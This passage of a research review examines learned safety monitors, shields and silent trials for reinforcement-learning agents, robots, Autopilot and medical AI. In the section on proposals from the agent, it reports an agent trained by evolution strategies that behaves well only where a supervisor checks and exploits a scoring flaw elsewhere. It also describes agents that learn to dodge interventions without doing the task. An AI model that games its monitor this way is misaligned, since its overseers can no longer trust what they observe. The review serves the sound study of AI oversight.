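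In the experiments, this evidence came from outside the agent's training. In the first task, a simulated point-shaped robot earns reward for circling fast but must stay within a strip narrower than the circle. For one version of the monitor, Wagener and colleagues simulated 10 million evenly spaced combinations of state and action, let the backup policy brake after each action, and trained neural networks on the results. Two other versions calculated the risk with a model of the robot. One model was exact, and the other assumed half the true mass, so that the modelled robot would stop sooner than the real one.

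All three versions led to more reward and fewer violations than the competing methods. But the networks had already learned from a complete grid of actions, including those the monitor would later block. The training totals apparently exclude the violations in these preparatory runs.

The main experiments also used a cost that rises as the robot approaches the edge of the strip. When Wagener and colleagues instead used a signal that appears only when the robot crosses the edge, only the version with the exact model still combined high reward with safe training. A warehouse monitor that learns from collisions likewise gets a signal only when a collision happens, unless engineers also give it the distance to the nearest shelf.

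In a second task, a simulated two-legged runner had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. A simple monitor that looked one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this monitor blocked every action in some states. The reward collected on the way into such a state can then outweigh the penalty, so the agent may learn to go there, and without the monitor it fails. Versions of the monitor that planned 16 steps ahead did not have this problem.

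### A price for each intervention

SAILR's threshold treats all overrides alike, regardless of how many more will follow. *DESTA* (Mguni, Islam and colleagues, 2023) instead applies a fixed penalty to every intervention and has a second agent, the safety agent, learn when intervening is worth that penalty. It models this as a Markov game, in which several agents act in the same environment, each with its own objective. The task agent maximises the reward. The safety agent minimises the sum of all future safety and intervention penalties, with later ones counting for less.

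At each step, both agents propose an action, and the safety agent decides whether to replace the task agent's action with its own. In theory, it should do so when

(future cost of staying out) − (future cost of stepping in) ≥ c,

where c is the charge for this intervention, and both future costs include the charges for later ones. The continuation policy is the agent under the monitor, whereas SAILR assumes the backup policy.

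Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points and each intervention a penalty of 2. If the robot makes the fast turn, it has a 3% chance of a collision and a 50% chance of needing an intervention later, for an expected penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. If the safety agent brakes now, the robot has a 0.5% chance of a collision and needs no further intervention, for an expected penalty of 0.5, not counting the penalty for braking. The difference is 3.5, which is more than the 2 points for intervening, so the safety agent steps in. If the intervention penalty were 10 and the probabilities stayed the same, the difference would be 7.5, which is less than 10, so the agent would allow the turn.

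Mguni and colleagues prove that a learning rule based on this condition finds the safety agent's best response to a given task agent. In practice, learning the future costs and the decision rule at the same time was unstable, so they trained the decision directly with a standard algorithm that makes choices more likely if they have led to lower costs.

The safety agent learns the results of staying out from live steps on which it does not intervene. Early in training, its decisions have little to do with danger, so it lets dangerous and harmless actions through alike. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, also encourages some randomness in the decisions. DESTA thus resembles random release, except that the release rate is unknown and probably falls as the safety agent becomes more certain. Once the agent has learned to override an action near the shelf almost every time, it gets almost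 no new evidence about that action.

According to the published pseudocode, the safety agent learns when to intervene from records of the state, its decision, the next state and the cost, but not the action the task agent proposed. If one in ten proposals near the shelf is a fast turn with a 12% risk and the others have a 1% risk, the safety agent learns only that not intervening has an average risk of 2.1%. That average may be too low to justify an intervention, in which case the safety agent would allow the fast turn along with the other proposals. Elsewhere, Mguni and colleagues describe the decision as depending on both proposed actions, which would allow the safety agent to distinguish the fast turn from the other proposals.

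They tested DESTA in three small simulated tasks against six standard learning methods.

- In a network of one-way routes, the goal was worth 100 points and each step cost 5. The shortest route led through a zone where each stop had a 50% chance of costing 100 points. DESTA found the best safe route, worth 70 points, faster than any other method.
- In a moon-landing game, a violation meant drifting too far to the side. DESTA had the lowest safety costs during and after training.
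- On a grid with dangerous squares, it also had the lowest safety cost, and most of its interventions were near the start.

DESTA also made existing agents safer, including a conventional route planner and an agent that had learned only to maximise reward. None of the six competing methods used a separate monitor, so the experiments do not show whether learning the value of an intervention works better than learning the risk of an action. Mguni and colleagues do not report how many interventions were unnecessary.

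### The intervention as the only penalty

When a person supervises a robot, their interventions can serve as a training signal that requires no measure of harm. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so the agent learns to act in ways that don't require anyone to step in. Like the Blocker, RLIF uses a supervisor's decisions as labels, but its penalty also spreads back to earlier steps, as the penalty for a collision does when a safety critic is trained.

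Luo and colleagues argue that people are often better at noticing a mistake than at correcting it. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, while a car trained to avoid interventions would learn to stay out of such situations.

This works only if the timing of the interventions carries information. Luo and colleagues assume that a supervisor intervenes with a high probability, such as 95%, when

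Q_ref(s, supervisor's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ,

and otherwise with a probability of only 5%. Q_ref is the supervisor's idea of how well things will go after an action, and δ is the shortfall that the supervisor tolerates. This is an advantage rule again, except that a person applies it and the designer never sees the values. Under this assumption, the limit on the trained agent's shortfall depends on the supervisor's judgement or the supervisor's own skill, whichever is better. A poor driver with good judgement can therefore train a good one.

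In simulation, Luo and colleagues compared supervisors who follow this rule with supervisors who intervene at random. They also trained agents to copy the supervisor's corrections. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, interventions follow the rule | RLIF, random interventions | Copying the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
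| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Informative timing of interventions mattered most when the supervisor was bad at the task. But in the hopping task, agents did fairly well even with random interventions, so something else must explain part of their success, perhaps the small set of examples they started with. Agents performed worse as the simulated supervisor's judgement got worse.

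Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, which it did successfully 95% of the time. A supervisor can easily see progress in these tasks, so the results don't show whether people time their interventions as well when they guard against a rare accident.

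### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

An agent can also avoid interventions by staying away from anything that might provoke one. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show this in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, where a supervisor intervenes only when a simulated lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. A warehouse robot could similarly avoid interventions by never entering an aisle.

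They explain the result by considering all policies that cause as few interventions as possible. If the supervisor corrects every departure from the best action, only the best policy is left. If the supervisor reacts to a single dangerous action, many policies are left, and most of them may be useless. Their own method, RIFT, chooses among these policies with the help of an earlier policy π₀ that already knows something about the task. It maximises the discounted sum of

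−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π, π₀),

where φ is the probability of an intervention, KL measures how far the new policy π departs from π₀, and ω sets the weight of this departure.

With RIFT, the lander learned to land. RIFT also handled delayed interventions, which worsened RLIF's performance. But when π₀ had learned only from interventions, RIFT hardly changed π₀'s success rate of nearly 50%. Pronovost and colleagues used only simulated supervisors.

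*GAINS* (2026) describes a similar failure when a robot had to open a cabinet. For about 3,000 steps, the original form of RLIF performed about as well as a version that also received rewards for success and penalties for unsafe behaviour. The original's performance then dropped rapidly because it was mainly learning to avoid interventions.

In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent learns when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while the robot's policy is still learning. A person can take over if both fail. This makes it safer for the agent to learn from not intervening, but whenever the person takes over, the outcome of not intervening is again unobserved.

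### Where the experience of staying out comes from

The methods differ in what they estimate, but each of them needs cases in which nobody stepped in.

| Method | What it estimates | Experience of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| SAILR | The extra risk of one action before the backup policy takes over | Simulated runs or a model of the robot |
| DESTA | The future cost that an intervention saves | Live steps that the safety agent lets through |
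| RLIF and RIFT | How likely the supervisor is to intervene | Live steps that the supervisor lets through |

In the log of 1,000 actions, the monitor blocked all 100 that it flagged, so the log doesn't show what would have happened if they had run. Learning the value of stepping in therefore makes it no easier to find how many harms the blocks prevented. Estimating the average effect of blocking takes fewer labels than finding what every blocked action would have done, but the monitor still has to let some flagged actions through, or a simulator has to run them.

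A monitor that learns the value of stepping in can correct false alarms caused by underestimating the risk of its own intervention, even while it keeps blocking. Suppose it estimates a risk of 12% for the fast turn and 2% for braking, and blocks the turn when the difference exceeds 5 percentage points. If 18 of the next 200 braking manoeuvres end in a collision, the estimate for braking rises towards 9%. The difference falls to about 3 points, and the monitor lets the robot turn. But if the monitor has overestimated the risk of the turn, and the true risk is only 3%, the braking manoeuvres provide no evidence of the error.

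Penalizing the monitor for each intervention helps with some of these mistakes. The monitor then allows actions when stepping in seems to prevent little harm, and their outcomes enter the log. A harmless turn with an estimated risk of 90% remains blocked unless the penalty is very high, and a penalty that high would also let many dangerous actions through.

RLIF doesn't need the missing label because it treats any action that makes the supervisor step in as a mistake. If the supervisor stops every turn at 2.0 metres per second and such turns are in fact safe, the agent still learns to avoid them, and this counts as an improvement under RLIF's measure.

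Even when the average is correct, the monitor can block actions unnecessarily. In the coin-toss example, 88 of the 100 turns ended safely. Suppose all 12 collisions happened on wet floor, but the log does not record whether the floor was wet. Braking every time is then the right decision on the available evidence, even though it prevents no collisions on dry floor. The monitor would need a record of the floor's condition to stop braking on dry floor.

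## Whether a monitor trained by observing stays accurate once it blocks

When a warehouse trains its monitor in an observe-only phase, all the data come from a robot that nobody stops, but once the monitor starts blocking, it has to judge a robot that it keeps stopping. Designers who favour observing first assume that what the monitor learned still holds after the switch. Those who favour early blocking object that the data don't come from the situation in which the monitor will be used.

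Once the monitor blocks actions, the robot reaches states it would not have reached alone and may propose different actions. The monitor also catches some of the robot's later mistakes, which makes earlier actions less risky.

### New states after a block

Suppose the monitor stops the robot halfway through a turn, leaving it at an angle in the aisle. The robot rarely stood this way when it drove freely, so the monitor has few examples of this position, and its next score could be too high or too low.

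As long as the robot's policy stays the same, episodes run as they did in the observe-only phase until the first block. The monitor's error rates from that phase therefore hold up to and including the first action it flags. If the monitor blocks one action in 1,000, independently of the others, only about 10% of 100-step episodes contain a block. If it blocks one action in ten, nearly all episodes contain a block, and most of the monitor's verdicts come after one.

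*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such states can matter to a robot's policy. It tested two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on a robot arm with an obstacle in its usual path in every run. Without a safety filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time, although it often finished the task anyway. With the filter, which changed each movement just enough to avoid a collision, it never did.

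| Model and task | Completed without filter | Completed with filter | Completed with filter after varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| π0.5, close a drawer | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The filter reduced the number of completed tasks in three of the four cases. Huang and colleagues attribute this to corrections that pushed the arm into positions missing from its training data. The last column supports their explanation. For these runs, the total number of demonstrations was the same, but people had demonstrated the tasks along curved and offset paths, without any obstacle.

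The filter in this experiment calculated distances from camera data instead of learning from outcomes, so the results don't measure a learned monitor's accuracy. But a learned monitor would probably have the same gap in its data. A designer could narrow the gap by starting some episodes in the observe-only phase with the robot stopped at odd angles.

Another precaution is to detect unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) recommends that a robot halt and ask for human help when its learned filter becomes unreliable. However, halting, like blocking, leaves the action's outcome unknown, so the situation stays unfamiliar to the filter unless the person labels it.

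### A risk of 20% that falls to 5%

Suppose the robot makes 100 fast turns during the observe-only phase, and 20 of them end in a collision a few steps later. The monitor learns that such a turn has a 20% risk. Once the monitor can block, it also checks the steps after the turn. If it would stop the robot in time to prevent 15 of those 20 collisions, the remaining risk is 5%.

With a threshold of 10%, the monitor blocks the turn, even though the risk is only 5% when the monitor is active. Its estimate of 20% is accurate only for a robot acting alone. The safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues had the same mismatch.

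The observe-only log contains most of what a designer needs to correct this error before the switch, because it includes the monitor's verdicts after each fast turn, even though they had no effect. The designer can find the first later flag after each turn and replace the recorded outcome with the risk of braking at that point. If there is no later flag, the recorded outcome stands. Estimating the risk of braking requires separate evidence about braking.

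Suppose the monitor later flags 15 of the 20 turns that ended in a collision and 25 of the 80 that ended safely. If braking at the flag ends in a collision 2% of the time, the 40 interventions result in 0.8 collisions on average. The monitor also misses 5 collisions, so the total is 5.8 per 100 turns, a risk of 5.8%.

The lower figure holds only if the monitor performs as well after the switch as it did in the log. If it catches only a third of the dangerous cases, the turn's risk is about 13%, and blocking it was right. Retraining on the corrected labels also changes the later verdicts that the correction relied on, so the designer has to repeat the calculation for each new version of the monitor.

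A designer can also overcorrect by assuming the safest possible behaviour after the turn, as many shields do, which can make the estimate too low. Uncorrected observe-only labels tend to produce false alarms instead, and blocking then hides them.

### Different proposals from the agent

An agent that keeps learning may change which actions it proposes after some are blocked. Suppose the 100 flagged actions in the earlier log included 40 fast turns, 25 of them harmful, and 60 other actions, 5 of them harmful. If the agent stops proposing fast turns, the monitor's precision falls from 30% to about 8%, although its score for each action is as accurate as before. The agent may also shift towards harmful actions that the monitor misses, as the Road Runner agent did.

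Langlois and Everitt analysed which of these responses to expect from different learning algorithms. They extended the Markov decision process with a rule that gives the probability of executing each action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. A monitor is one such rule. The algorithms differ in how much of this rule they account for.

- Q-learning estimates the value of an executed action from its reward and the best action in the next state. It assumes that the agent will be free to take that best action, so it learns the policy that would be best without a monitor.
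- Sarsa uses one particular next action instead of the best one. If this action comes from the agent's own policy, a version called virtual Sarsa, the algorithm also ignores the monitor.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the environment actually received. It takes later overrides into account but not the override of the current action.
- Evolution strategies try out slightly different policies and keep changes that raise the total reward. They take every effect of the monitor into account, including how the policy looks to it.

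Langlois and Everitt tested all four in a small simulated world. The agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Doing the task properly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the scoring earns 3 and 1. If the agent goes to the real task, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

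| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In the real task | Reward for this choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

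Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategies got the highest reward by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because their attempts to exploit the flaw are visible to the supervisor.

In the warehouse, a robot trained with Q-learning might keep proposing fast turns however often the monitor blocks them. The monitor would keep receiving the kinds of proposals it was trained on, but it could never be switched off. A robot trained with empirical Sarsa might avoid aisles where it expects to be stopped. Evolution strategies would favour any rewarding action that gets past the monitor, so the miss rate measured during observation could be far lower than the rate once the monitor starts blocking.

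These responses can depend on how the system logs overrides. The analysis assumes the algorithm receives the executed action. If the log instead pairs the outcome with the proposed action, the override becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning can learn to account for it.

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa also require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A strict monitor prevents this. If the agent keeps a separate value for each action, the value of a blocked action stays at its starting guess. Depending on that guess, the agent may keep proposing the action or never propose it.

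### Snake players tested without their shield

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents trained with a shield behave without it. Their agents played a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At each crossing, the shield calculated the risk of a collision in each corridor and blocked any corridor whose risk was above a threshold.

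The agents trained for 270,000 steps with deep Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. One trained without a shield, and another with a shield that blocked any action with a risk above 1%. Two more trained with what Könighofer and colleagues call informed shields, which also penalize the agent 100 points for each action they block. One informed shield used the 1% threshold and the other used 50%.

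Each final policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 1% shield. In the version below, the rewards encouraged the agent to take risks to cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Shield at 1% | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
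| Informed shield at 1% | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield at 50% | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

All three shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one but did worse once the shield was removed. Telling the agent which actions the shield had blocked helped, but even the stricter informed shield made up less than half of the difference in wins. With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well.

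A more cautious agent, which received no extra reward for cutting off its opponent, showed a similar pattern. The versions trained with shields collided more often once the shields were removed than the version trained without one. The informed shield with the 1% threshold reduced these collisions considerably.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agents learned less from the penalties than from real collisions because the penalties came too early. A blocked action might have led to a collision only several steps later, so the penalty was harder to connect with the danger. In the risk-taking version, the shielded agents also concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples, a strategy that is much more dangerous without a shield.

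In theory, Q-learning should learn the policy that is best without a shield, even when trained with one. The shielded Snake agents did not, probably because they never executed the blocked actions and so never learned how bad a collision was. The comparison apparently uses one trained policy per method, so differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

The Snake shield is calculated from a model of the game, so blocking could not make its risk estimates worse. But the experiment suggests that an agent may become careless once a learned monitor starts blocking its actions. In the earlier log, the monitor caught 30 of 39 harmful actions and missed 9. If the robot proposed twice as many harmful actions, the monitor would miss 18 even if it were just as accurate.

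### Errors in states that the learner creates

The trouble with new states is an example of a more general result about systems whose decisions determine what they see next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to copy an expert. Suppose such a program makes a mistake with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. When it acts alone for T steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

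T²ε.

The chance that it makes a mistake at some point is at most Tε, and after one mistake it may be in unfamiliar states for up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, this allows 10 extra mistakes. If the program instead has the error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over right after it. With u = 1, the limit in the example is 0.1 mistakes. These are worst-case limits, but Ross and colleagues note that the first one can't be improved in general.

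They propose a training method called DAgger to get a low error rate in the program's own states.

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The program performs the task, and the expert labels every state it visits with the right action.
3. The system adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the program.
4. The second and third steps repeat.

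After enough rounds, at least one version of the program performs nearly as well in the states it reaches itself as the best single program could on all the data collected. In a kart-racing game, a program trained only on an expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it studied, because the laps were too similar to show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a program trained only on the expert's play often got stuck right in front of one.

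A monitor can have the same problem. If it stops the robot unnecessarily next to a shelf, its predictions for a stationary robot there may be so uncertain that it blocks every attempt to move away. A designer who follows DAgger would let the monitor block for a while, label the states the robot reaches, and retrain on both these and the observe-only data. This supports alternating between observing and blocking instead of switching once.

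DAgger's expert can label a state without anyone trying the action, but a monitor that learns from outcomes needs the action to be tried. Alternating whole phases therefore leaves a gap. The observe-only phase records the outcomes of flagged actions only in states that an unblocked robot reaches, so their outcomes remain unknown in the states that the robot reaches when the monitor blocks. Latent shielding, which alternated shielded and unshielded episodes, partly avoids this problem because its world model learns where an action leads in the next step, which doesn't depend on whether the shield is on.

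To get both, the designer can release one randomly chosen flagged action partway through a blocking phase, then resume blocking. The robot makes the fast turn in a state that blocking produced, and the monitor checks the steps that follow. In the earlier example, this test has a 5% risk, compared with 20% if the robot continued alone.

DAgger's guarantee also assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way throughout. For a monitor, the environment includes the agent, which may still be learning. The monitor may also change while the agent learns. In their 2025 article on shields, Könighofer and colleagues point out that algorithms that normally settle on a policy still do so under a shield, as long as the shield's corrections stay fixed. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, updating the shield more often lowered the reward in some worlds. A designer could alternate between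 training the agent with the monitor fixed and retraining the monitor with the agent fixed, but neither result proves that this process would settle.

### Checking the monitor again after the switch

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, address the switch directly. Their filter has a learned value function V, which estimates the safety margin that a learned backup policy can maintain from a given state. If the margin after the agent's next action is zero or less, the backup policy takes over. Since V may be too optimistic, they first measure its errors. They run the system with the filter on, pick one state from each run, and simulate the backup policy from there to find the true margin V*. Each state gets an error score of

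max(0, V − V*).

They then subtract a high percentile of these scores, q, from every estimate. If V is 0.15 and q is 0.20, the corrected margin is −0.05, so the backup policy takes over even though the original filter would have let the agent continue.

This correction makes the filter intervene at different times, so the system may reach states that differ from those in the calibration data. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this can invalidate the first guarantee. They therefore run the corrected filter from new starting states, record the smallest safety margin in each run, and calculate a second guarantee from these runs.

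The method tests the system that will actually operate, and a warehouse could apply the same principle by testing its monitor again after blocking begins. But the error score is zero whenever V underestimates safety, so it doesn't count the errors that cause false alarms. The second guarantee covers only whether the system stays safe, so a filter that stopped the robot at every step could satisfy it.

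### An experiment that would isolate the switch

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that measures a learned monitor's false alarms and misses both before and after it starts blocking. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a monitor that reads the internal signals of a robot's policy, but only on completed runs, so nothing acted on its warnings. It states that a deployment test would have to measure false alarms, misses and how early the warnings come, using new starting conditions and thresholds set on separate data.

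The missing experiment needs a simulator that can save and restore its complete state. The designer would train a monitor in an observe-only phase, fix its weights and threshold, and then run copies of the same agent under four conditions.

| | Monitor observes | Monitor blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent no longer learns | Baseline | Shows the effect of new states |
| Agent keeps learning | Shows changes that happen without blocking | Adds the agent's response to blocking |

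At each proposed action, the simulator would save the state and carry out the action in two copies of it. In one copy, the agent would continue alone, and in the other, the monitor would check the later steps. Every action would then have a label from each copy, even if the monitor had blocked it. Comparing the two labels would show how much the monitor overestimates risk by ignoring its own later interventions.

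The main results should be the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks and the share of harmful actions that it allows. Precision would be misleading because it changes with the mix of actions the agent proposes. An experiment would need about 310 harmful actions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from 77% to 67%. If 3.9% of proposed actions are harmful, that means about 8,000 proposals per condition, and more in practice because actions in the same episode resemble each other.

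Researchers should run the same tests on a second monitor, trained for the same number of steps but blocking from the first episode. This monitor would have training data from the states that blocking produces, but no outcomes for the actions it blocked. Comparing its errors with the first monitor's would show which kind of missing data causes more errors in that environment.

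## When the harm of an observe-only phase can be accepted

Each condition needs 310 harmful actions. These would use only computing time in a simulator, but in a working warehouse they would be 310 collisions, and the designer would have to decide whether the information is worth the damage.

### How many harms a designer has to see

As with random release, estimating a rare harm rate to within about 10% takes about 100 observed harms, because the relative error after k harms is about 1/√k. The laboratory agents in earlier sections often committed hundreds or thousands of violations, so their harm rates were easy to estimate. But if one turn in 10,000 ends in a collision, a fleet of robots that makes 5,000 turns a day would need a million turns, or 200 days, to produce 100 collisions.

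Showing that the rate is below some limit takes less time. If each action causes harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm in n actions is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n actions without harm, the designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this means 30,000 clean turns, or six days.

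However, the fleet is likely to complete the 30,000 turns without a collision only if its true collision rate is far below the limit. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have three collisions on average and a 5% chance of none. At 1 in 100,000, the chance of none is 74%. If one collision happens, it takes about 47,000 turns to show that the rate is below the same limit. Real fleets need more turns, because turns in the same aisle on the same day resemble each other.

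Measuring false alarms involves much less harm than measuring misses. Suppose a trained monitor flags 1% of harmless turns and 90% of those that would end in a collision. In 10,000 observed turns, it flags about 100 harmless ones, which is enough to estimate its false-alarm rate to within about 10% of its value. Those turns include only about one collision, which isn't enough to tell whether the monitor catches 90% of collisions or 50%. With 100 collisions, the 90% figure would have a typical error of 3 percentage points. A short observe-only phase can therefore reveal false alarms that blocking would hide, but counting misses this way takes many more collisions, and misses would come to light even with blocking on.

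Training a monitor from scratch also requires many examples of harm. The Pong Blocker of Saunders and colleagues learned from about 120 attempted catastrophes. If the robots collide once in every 10,000 turns, they would have to make 1.2 million turns to provide 120 examples.

A designer can shorten the wait by counting a more frequent event that tends to accompany harm. *AI as an intervention*, an article on medical AI, recommends measuring such a "proximal" outcome when a model runs in the background. If the robot passes within five centimetres of a shelf in one turn out of 100, 10,000 turns provide 100 near misses. But near misses may not predict collisions well. A robot that steers precisely can pass close to every shelf without touching one, and collisions may have a different cause, such as a wet floor.

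### A dropped parcel or an injury

Suppose the fleet makes a million turns a year and the monitor needlessly stops 10,000 of them, each costing $0.25 in lost time. The designer watches 10,000 turns without blocking, then adjusts the monitor so that it raises half as many false alarms and misses no more collisions than before. This saves $1,250 a year. Blocking would have prevented about 0.9 collisions during the 10,000 observed turns.

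If a collision means a dropped parcel worth $50, the observe-only phase costs $45 and pays for itself in about two weeks. If it means an injury that the designer is willing to price at $100,000, the phase costs $90,000 and takes 72 years to pay for itself. The phase pays for itself within a year only if a collision costs less than about $1,400. Many people would also reject this calculation for injuries, because the injured person gains nothing from faster deliveries.

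The result changes if false alarms are themselves dangerous. Suppose one needless stop in 5,000 injures someone, perhaps because a forklift driver runs into the robot from behind. Removing 5,000 needless stops a year would then prevent one injury every year, while the observe-only phase causes about one injury in total. Blocking from the start would no longer be the cautious choice for a fleet that will run for several years.

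Severity also depends on whether someone can undo the damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades the harm done by Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a company's live database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. An engineer may be able to restore the deleted rows from a backup, but the company can't undo a leak once strangers have copied the code.

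According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits to files inside the user's project skip Claude Code's safety classifier because the user can review and reverse them through version control. OpenAI says the reviewer for its own coding agent should block destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

A designer could divide an observe-only phase in the same way, letting the agent carry out flagged actions that someone can undo and blocking the rest. This only works if someone notices the damage before a backup expires or other work depends on an altered file. The designer also can't measure false alarms about irreversible actions this way.

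### Tesla's silent comparison

In 2016, Tesla announced a plan for an observe-only phase in its customers' cars. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reprints the announcement. Tesla wanted Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to rely more on radar, but radar can mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. When the road rises towards an overhead sign or dips under a bridge, the car appears to be heading straight for the structure. Maps and satellite positioning are not accurate enough to tell whether the car will pass underneath, and by the time the slope changes, it is too late to brake.

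ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers* quotes Tesla's warning that unnecessary braking could cause injury. The cars would therefore take no action at first. They would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects, compare when they would have braked with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of objects to ignore. The cars would begin to brake mildly once the data showed that false braking would be rare, according to *Upgrading Autopilot*, Tech Insider's archived copy of the announcement.

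The plan needed only a few observations per object because a bridge doesn't change between one car and the next. Once five cars have passed under it, it is almost certainly high enough. By contrast, after five robots make a fast turn safely, the 95% upper limit on the risk is still about 45%. The 3/n rule applies when each outcome depends on chance, but most of the uncertainty here was about a fixed fact, whether the bridge was high enough.

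The list still works only if the object is the same next time. If a truck has stopped under a listed bridge, the radar might pick up a similar signal, and the earlier safe passages would provide no evidence about the truck. The planned comparison was also much better for finding unnecessary braking than for showing that the car would brake when necessary, since drivers would normally brake for a real obstacle themselves.

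### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals test prediction models in a similar way. In a silent trial, also called a "shadow trial", a model makes predictions about current patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of evidence about how medical AI performs in the hospitals that use it.

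*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, the model ranked a kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't 90% of the time. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney.

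The researchers first suspected that the new patients differed from the original ones, who were older on average. Adjusting for age and for the side of the affected kidney raised the score only to 51%. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, so the model's inputs differed even after the same processing. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 84%. After retraining on both datasets, the model scored 92% in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys. It flagged 99% of the kidneys that surgeons operated on, but also about half of the others.

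No child had to be harmed to reveal this error. The trial could also be small because surgery was common, with 136 of the 523 kidneys in the first trial falling in the surgery group. If the model had instead predicted a one-in-10,000 complication, the trial would have included almost no cases, although it would still have shown that the model flagged everyone.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies of medical AI after development, some of them silent trials. Models that did well on past data often did worse in new settings. But in one study that monitored a model in real time and hid its output from clinicians, performance stayed stable despite changes in the hospital. El Arab and colleagues caution that direct evidence from live use is limited and comes mostly from high-income countries and radiology.

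Silent trials differ in how good their labels are. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. Every stay ends, so each prediction has an outcome, although clinicians help decide when a patient leaves. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers reviewed an AI system's hidden findings afterwards. Later treatment does not change an X-ray image, so another radiologist can still check it. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons operated, but nobody can know whether an operated kidney would have recovered without surgery.

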